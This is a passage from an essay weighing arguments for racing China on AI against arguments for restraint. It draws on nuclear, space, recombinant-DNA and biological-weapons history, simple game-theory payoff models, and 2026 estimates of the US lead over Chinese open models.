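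House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America "lose our edge to China" and rejected an international agency to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). But he added that AI companies should slow down if they want to. If all the leading companies did so, the edge would shrink as much as under a moratorium. His remarks therefore fit an objection to regulation better than a belief that any slowdown would be a disaster.

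Chinese officials reject the idea of a race, at least in public. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who responded to the American debate by saying that "vicious competition" serves no one's interests. It also quotes Chinese analysts who suspect a trick. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no American company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. American officials say much the same about China. But Beijing may have its own reasons for caution. The head of China's Ministry of State Security argued in September that AI threatens Communist Party rule and called for tighter control, according to *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026).

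### The Manhattan Project

Fear of a rival did start the Manhattan Project. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Nobody in London or Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe.

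The German programme stalled just as the American one began to grow. Mark Walker's history *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how the German army decided early in 1942 that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the research back to civilians. The US Army took over the American work that summer. The Germans felt little pressure to hurry, partly because they thought they were ahead. In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten captured German scientists, and several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

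By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission Groves had sent to Europe, found it that November in papers at Strasbourg. The American effort didn't slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, later recalled that his staff had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

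By then the project had other purposes. Many of its scientists hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save lives. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project spent nearly $2 billion and produced nothing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to quit for that reason. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the most common motive for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

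The Manhattan Project is good evidence for starting a crash programme when a dangerous rival might be ahead. But the Allies did most of the work after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb, and when they learned this, almost nobody proposed stopping.

Winning the race to build an atomic bomb gave the United States a four-year nuclear monopoly. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the Americans had the bomb. American work also helped the Soviet Union catch up. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on.

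Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, presents the American response to the Soviet bomb as a model for AI. He says that the United States pursued international collaboration instead of trying to win at all costs. His account omits that President Harry Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb within months, and that the American stockpile grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

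### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The table compares forecasts of how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would have in about 1961 with the actual number.

| Source | Soviet long-range missiles, about 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, August 1958 | 1,000 |
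| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
| US intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number deployed | about 4 |

The early estimates were so high largely because analysts calculated what Soviet factories could produce and had little evidence of what they were actually producing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. Satellite photographs resolved the uncertainty in 1961.

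By then the United States was ahead, but it kept building. Desmond Ball found in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles for largely political reasons. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. Around 1970, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in long-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much these Soviet moves were a reaction to the American build-up, but the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped to produce an arms race.

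Aschenbrenner's argument has a similar weakness when he says that America should assume it will face a "full-throated" Chinese effort. He infers this from what China could do. The assumption may be prudent, since American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. But a government that always assumes the worst will sometimes race against a rival that isn't racing, and that rival may then start racing in response.

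### Sputnik and Apollo

The Action Plan itself compares the AI race to the space race, which began when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Launching second did the United States little harm, and its own satellite followed less than four months later. Walter McDougall points out in *…the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) that Sputnik even helped, because no country protested when it passed overhead. That set a precedent for the American spy satellites that later disproved the missile gap.

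Kennedy chose the Moon because he thought the United States could get there first. In April 1961 he asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, which space project promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet programme, *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), shows that Moscow didn't commit to a landing until August 1964, so the Americans were racing alone for the first three years.

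Winning the race to the Moon brought the United States mainly prestige, along with moon rocks and a large early market for integrated circuits. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon, the last in December 1972, and nobody has since. John Logsdon, in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010), judges Apollo a political success but thinks its effect on the American space programme was negative on balance, because it led nowhere. The Soviet Union remained a space power and launched the first space station in 1971. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts had to buy seats on Russian rockets for nine years. If AI is like this, the winner will gain mainly prestige, and its rivals will get AI too.

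Apollo also shows that a country can pause in the middle of a race and still win. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA flew no crews for the next twenty months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it reached the Moon first. The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 in April 1967 despite known faults, and its parachute failed, killing the pilot, Vladimir Komarov.

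### When is racing the best move?

These cases show that people can misjudge a race, but they don't show that racing is always a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma began with scores for each outcome, but those scores can instead come from the value of winning and the risk of losing control of the AI.

Suppose two countries are building superintelligence. For each, winning is worth 1, sharing the technology is worth 0.6, losing to the other is worth 0.2, and losing control of the AI is worth 0. If both go slowly, there is a 5 percent chance that they lose control and a 95 percent chance that they share the technology, so each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

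Now suppose the risk of losing control of the AI rises to 20 percent if one or both countries race. A country that races alone wins if the AI stays under control, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and its rival's is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If both race, each has an even chance of winning (1) or losing (0.2), which averages 0.6, so each has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The table also shows the results for a risk of 50 percent.

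| A country's choice | 20% risk, rival goes slowly | 20% risk, rival races | 50% risk, rival goes slowly | 50% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At 20 percent, the result is again a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 0.48, when they could have had 0.57.

When the risk from racing is 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 0.50, so a country should go slowly if it expects its rival to do so, but should still race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because both sides will cooperate if each trusts the other enough. With these numbers, a country should go slowly if it is at least 74 percent sure that its rival will. The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk from racing passes 43 percent.

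The numbers are invented, and different assumptions can change the answer. For example, the risk in the table is the same whether one country races or both do. If the risk were 50 percent with one racer and 90 percent with two, each country would do better by going slowly even if its rival raced, since it would get 0.10 instead of 0.06.

To avoid a race, both countries also have to agree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 20 percent, it will race, and the other will then race too, even if it puts the risk at 50 percent. A president who calls the warnings a hoax could therefore start a race that better-informed governments on both sides would have avoided.

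The table also assumes that each country chooses once and can't react. In practice, a country that catches its rival cheating can start racing too. If it notices soon enough to race on equal terms, the cheater gets 0.48 instead of 0.80. Even at a 20 percent risk, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is above about 72 percent. So the race argument depends heavily on how well each side can monitor the other.

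Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it finishes first. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The model also includes *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy to see a rival build safe AI as to build it itself, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

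If there are two teams and each knows how skilled the other is, the leader can take this much care, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the other to cut corners and overtake:

care = lead / enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's care is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's care rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The team behind could overtake, but only by lowering its care to just under 0.3. It would then have a 30 percent chance of a safe victory worth 1, which is no better than a 60 percent chance of a safe defeat worth 0.5.

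This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, and a government can work on both. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. But their model leaves out agreements, and each country would need this knowledge to check that the other was keeping one.

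### What is there to win?

All these models assume a prize for coming first. Scott Alexander questions this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but America did not dominate the world because of it, and today every developed country has electric power. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander compares most AI progress to the stealth bomber instead, since a country two years behind still has AI that is only slightly worse.

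His objection matters because a modest prize for winning can turn the dilemma into an assurance game even when racing isn't very dangerous. If winning were worth 0.65 and losing 0.55, racing alone at a 20 percent risk would bring only 0.52, less than the 0.57 from going slowly together.

Alexander allows one exception, a *fast takeoff*, in which AI passes some threshold and then improves itself enormously within days or months. A country six months behind might then never catch up. But he thinks nobody could control such an AI, because nobody would have time to correct its faults between versions. He complains that people call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but then say that any delay would be fatal because of the race.

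That criticism applies to Trump, who says both that the robots won't take over and that whoever wins AI wins everything, but not to Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expects a fast takeoff, takes the danger seriously and thinks a country with a long enough lead could manage it. His position is consistent, but it requires a takeoff slow enough to steer and fast enough that China can't catch up. Alexander also argues that it would hardly matter which leader controlled a superintelligence, since there would be plenty for everyone and only a sadist would refuse to share. This argument is less convincing because it relies on the goodwill of a ruler whom nobody could remove.

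Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI differs from an arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross safely by walking carefully, but someone who runs because a neighbour might run first could drown them all. In the payoff table, this is a reason to expect a high risk from racing, and perhaps a higher one with each extra racer. People who believe that superintelligence would be easy to control can reject her comparison, but rivalry with China is not enough to refute it, since racing by Chinese developers would carry the same danger.

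Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody defines a "lead". Different countries can lead in test scores, cyberattacks, robotics, factories and the use of AI in hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. It would matter, for example, if China could attack American weapons through their software and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. A higher place on a leaderboard would not by itself win a war, because a country would still have to find the minerals, build the drones and train the crews.

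He also worries that if America were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, China might attack Taiwan or American data centres while it still could. Aschenbrenner, who hopes to offer China a deal at that moment, admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". Gaining a lead large enough to make America safe in his sense could therefore be very dangerous.

Supporters of the race can still reply that promises to slow down are hard to verify. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but an inspector can't easily tell from outside what the computers are doing, and a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick. As a first step, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 on a system for warning each other about AI incidents. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on the plan in October. The next month Bessent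 said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel and expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps don't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

### How large is the American lead?

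By early December 2026, the best public American models were about three months ahead of the best Chinese model with downloadable ("open") weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Kimi with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach the same score on a broad index of abilities. Fable reached that score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days before 3 December.

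Other measures produce different estimates. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. The choice of test explains part of the difference. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

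The size of the American lead also depends on the skill being tested. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said in July that an earlier Kimi model had "all but erased" the lead, after the model beat the best American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. British and American government testers then found the same model far behind at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The second result matters more by Bauschard's standard, although CAISI warned that its estimate of Kimi's overall cyber ability came from a single test with 41 tasks.

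Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage difference in test scores is a poor measure of time or military power, and it can change within weeks. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

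All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the American lead could be longer. The United States also has far more computing power. Hyams cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. But a lead of three months, or even eight, is much shorter than the two years that Aschenbrenner considered healthy in 2024. By his standard, the United States still has little time to spare for safety after two years of racing.

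Racing faster may not lengthen the lead, because Chinese companies learn from American models. They use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so each new American model gives them something better to copy. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms do this to closed American models, and he called for more open American models to compete with those firms (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Aschenbrenner's own remedy was to lock down the laboratories, which protects a lead without speeding up development. Hyams adds that a government truly afraid of China would not have let Nvidia resume selling AI chips there.

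How quickly China would catch up matters more to a decision about slowing down than how far behind it is now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some Chinese progress is homegrown and some comes from American models, smuggled chips and spying. If American companies halved their pace and China did not, China would take six months to close a three-month gap. If China also slowed by a quarter because it had less to copy, it would take a year. Preventing distillation would slow China further. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal to Chinese models and American companies can act against it.

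## Has any society held back a technology it could have built?

The race argument assumes that a rival will not hold back. A broader argument for acceleration is that nobody can hold back a sufficiently useful technology for long. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way.

### The case for inevitability

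Barnett and colleagues draw some of their evidence from inventions that several people made independently, such as aluminium smelting, the telephone and the jet engine. Hans von Ohain first ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. They also point to societies that developed the same things without contact. Writing, for example, appeared on clay in Mesopotamia and on bark paper in Mesoamerica. They infer that most problems have one efficient solution, which people find soon after it comes within reach. They estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

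Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one person's refusal to build a technology makes little difference. If Bell had given up on the telephone, the world would still have had Gray's. But the list of simultaneous inventions includes only technologies that somebody built, so it is poor evidence about what happens when a rule or a shared worry stops everyone.

"Soon" is also vague. Whittle patented his engine in 1930, but in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he couldn't spare the £5 renewal fee and the Air Ministry wouldn't pay it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

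Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that countries have resisted some technologies, but reply that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They think the real test is a technology with irreplaceable powers, such as nuclear weapons. They also cite failed attempts at control. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. A traveller could carry a machine's design in his head, and anyone could copy the software. These cases are good evidence that an AI algorithm would leak, but weaker evidence that governments couldn't control the chips that run it.

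Their reply also makes the claim of inevitability hard to test. If they count every technology that people gave up as not tempting enough, no case can be evidence against the claim.

Amodei made a similar argument in an essay in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted a passage in which he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain at all. He was referring to the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn. But he didn't say restraint was impossible, and that September he asked for a slowdown himself.

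### How the critics choose their cases

Grace thinks people make real choices about technology. She lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including fracking and recreational drugs. One entry is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She offers the list as guesses, and we can't tell from it how often people hold back, because she chose only cases where they did.

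In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite drug regulation and American nuclear power as proof that people can stop a technology. They do so even though they complain that drug regulators cause more deaths than they prevent and that heavy regulation ruined American nuclear power.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, uses a stricter rule. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases in which someone could have expected to capture a large gain but gave it up because of harm to others. By October 2023 it had investigated only three, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The main weakness, as Korzekwa (2023)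 pointed out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is that society stood to gain hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, but it isn't clear that anyone in a position to act could have collected the money. Faster COVID-19 vaccines, for example, would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer much more.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, uses the broadest definition in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which includes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never tried, whatever the reason. Maas has said that his working list has about 160 candidates, many of which need more study. Some involve a real choice, as when the United States gave up its plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles. Others hardly count as restraint. Weavers, for example, went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody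 saw the opportunity. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries surely mattered too.

Maas also explains why people may underrate restraint. People remember the weapons that countries built but largely forget those that were planned and never built, such as the physicist Edward Teller's bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Later readers also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

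Nuclear weapons come closest to providing a base rate. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, but only nine countries, about a quarter of that number, have nuclear weapons today. So even in the example that Barnett and colleagues prefer, most governments that considered the technology held back, though many did so under an ally's pressure or protection.

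But a technology needs only one builder to exist. If each of 38 governments independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is only about 2 percent. If only five governments can build the technology, that chance rises to 59 percent. A complete ban is therefore much more plausible while few governments are able to break it.

### Eight cases compared

| Technology | Expected gain | Who held back | How others could check | How long | Did restraint fail? |
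|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Medicines, crops, basic knowledge | Molecular biologists, then funders | Colleagues knew each other's work; funders could withhold money | Halt from July 1974 to February 1975, then strict rules | No; scientists ended the halt on purpose |
| Human cloning | Small and decades away | Many governments, most scientists | National laws, oversight of clinics | Since 1997 | No confirmed case |
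| Heritable gene editing | Fewer inherited diseases | Scientists, many governments | National laws, ethics boards | Since 2015 | Yes; a Chinese scientist edited embryos that became three children, and went to prison |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Parties to a treaty, now 188 states | No inspections | Since 1975 | Yes; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Nuclear weapons | Security, prestige | Most countries that considered them | Inspectors, satellites, detection of tests | Since a 1970 treaty | Partly; nine countries have them |
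| Supersonic airliners | Journeys in half the time, doubtful profits | US Congress and aviation regulator | Anyone below could hear the boom | Funding ended in 1971; overland ban from 1973, which Trump ordered repealed in 2025 | Partly; Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 |
| Geoengineering tests | Knowledge that could be worth trillions a year | Climate scientists, environmental groups | Funding decisions, permits | Since the 1970s, less strictly since 2006 | Partly; a start-up released a few balloons in 2022 |
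| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | COVID-19 vaccines perhaps a month sooner | Drug companies, ethics boards | Boards must approve each trial | Since 1974 | Partly; researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 |

Restraint explains only part of this. Concorde struggled to make money even where it could fly, so American companies may have lost little by not competing.

Geoengineering offers the largest gain in the table. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Most climate scientists oppose the research needed to show that it is safe, so governments don't try it. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a flight in Sweden after protests, even though it would only have tested equipment. The taboo depended on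 a fairly small community. After the chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

In geoengineering and vaccine trials, most of the gain would have gone to the public, while the people who approved them would have taken the blame for any disaster. Korzekwa thinks this imbalance helps explain why regulators can block things worth billions. A company that expects to keep the profits has a much stronger reason to fight the regulators.

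### Asilomar

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Paul Berg at Stanford about Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a tense conversation in which Berg dismissed the worry. Berg then discussed the risk with colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

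Other scientists soon found easier ways to join DNA from different species, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and it worked. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind involved genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

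The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The riskiest experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some also required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies that took no NIH money followed the rules voluntarily. Within a few years scientists found that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules.

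Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, attributed the success partly to the fact that scientists had raised the alarm themselves. They stood to lose from a halt, so the public trusted them, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He doubted that the same approach would work where people had money at stake or disagreed deeply about ethics. Little money was at stake in 1975, since Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first large company to use the technique, only the next year. The scientists also wanted to continue, and the pause delayed them by only months.

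Restraint over recombinant DNA was less universal than it seemed. Cobb notes that before the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet Union had already begun Ferment, a secret programme to make biological weapons with the technology. Biological warfare wasn't on the agenda at Asilomar.

### The Soviet weapons programme

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for any other country. Britain then proposed a treaty that would ban even research on them and allow inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A few months before countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which dated from 1928. It became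 by far the largest that any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as a civilian drug and vaccine company. It had about forty sites, and roughly half of its staff did work on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Even an inspector inside might have struggled to tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one. Elsewhere, at least seven or eight factories were ready to start making germs within a year of an order, with a total capacity of thousands of tons.

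In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme in Moscow as many as fifteen times. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but he left the same officers in charge. Talks about inspections ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

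After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this did not cause the Soviet decision to break the treaty. But his 2012 history, written with Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to produce much more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both could be true, because a country that has already decided to cheat may cheat more if it thinks its rival is cheating too.

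The treaty had some success. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that in its first fifty years, no state was documented to have attacked another with biological weapons. The United States also did not restart its own programme when it learned of the cheating. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Soviet germ weapons could reach Europe and China but not the American mainland outside Alaska. A government without those advantages might have responded differently.

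### Would restraint on AI last?

These cases show that people sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but not that restraint lasts when the gains are large, cheating is easy to hide and rivals are armed. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on biological weapons even though the military gain was doubtful.

The gains from frontier AI are much larger, and companies can keep a good part of them. Korzekwa expected this in 2023, and the leading developers' fast-growing revenue has since confirmed it. Maas adds that projects with nothing to sell until the end have been easier to abandon, whereas AI companies can sell each version as they go. Grace's best reply is that the size of the gain depends on the danger. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it, and a machine that would probably kill its makers should be just as unattractive. But the danger will deter the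 people in charge only if they believe in it, and Trump doesn't.

Cheating would be harder to hide than it was with biological weapons. The largest AI data centres use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, and satellites can photograph them. Their chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could therefore track advanced chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors track uranium, but they would still need a way to tell what the chips are being used for.

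Counting chips would also become less useful over time. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year. After four years it would need only about 1,200, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

The main rivals, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so neither can safely force the other to comply. But only a few companies in those two countries can build the most capable systems, which makes an agreement easier to reach than it would be among 38 governments.

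Even a good record of holding back other technologies might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. Korzekwa worries that a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even one violation of a ban on AI, like the one violation of the ban on gene-edited babies, could be catastrophic.

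Nuclear proliferation is probably the closest comparison, because it also involves large gains, armed rivals and facilities that are hard to hide. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without stopping it.

### Delay and prevention

Slowing a technology can be valuable even if nobody can stop it. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which Grace cites, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. "Eventually" could mean next year or in a thousand years, so even this conjecture is compatible with pausing or pacing a technology.

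Grace thinks people too easily dismiss a temporary delay as worthless. One extra year gives humanity eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny share of them would have to go into useful safety work for the delay to be worthwhile. Governments and public opinion can also change in that time. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so restraint by the leader alone wouldn't gain much time. Grace replies that regulation and public distaste often slow technologies by far more than a year or two.

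A delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Barnett and colleagues think that order is roughly fixed, but Drago argues that people can develop safer technologies before more dangerous ones. Asilomar is a small example. The weakened bacteria that the scientists wanted did not yet exist, so Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year producing a suitable strain while the experiments that required it were on hold. The delay was useful because scientists knew what they needed to make and could test whether it worked. AI researchers have not yet agreed on a comparable test for when it would be safe to resume.

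## Can an unprecedented technology be judged by earlier ones?

Nuclear proliferation may be the closest comparison for a ban on AI, but to predict what AI will do, people compare it with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, or the arrival of humans among less capable animals. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, and some people reject them all because they think nothing like AI has ever existed.

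### What four reference classes predict

The table shows what someone would expect from AI if they judged it by only one class of past cases.

| Reference class | How fast AI changes the world | Catastrophe | Who is in control | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Over decades | Many accidents, none of which ends humanity | People, who write rules as they learn | Help people adopt AI, and regulate its uses |
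| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Within a few years, once growth takes off | Humanity survives, but many ways of life don't | Nobody in particular | Prepare for upheaval and share the gains |
| Nuclear weapons | Suddenly, for the few countries that have them | Possible every year, avoided so far | Governments that can destroy one another | Limit who can build it, inspect, and deter |
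| A more capable species | Slowly at first, then permanently | Common for the less capable species | The more capable species | Don't build it until people know how to control it |

Accelerationists can find support in several historical comparisons, but they can't consistently use electricity to reassure people about safety and nuclear weapons to argue for urgency. Nuclear weapons gave the first country to build them a large advantage, but if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a country that gets it a year late will lose little.

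### Electricity

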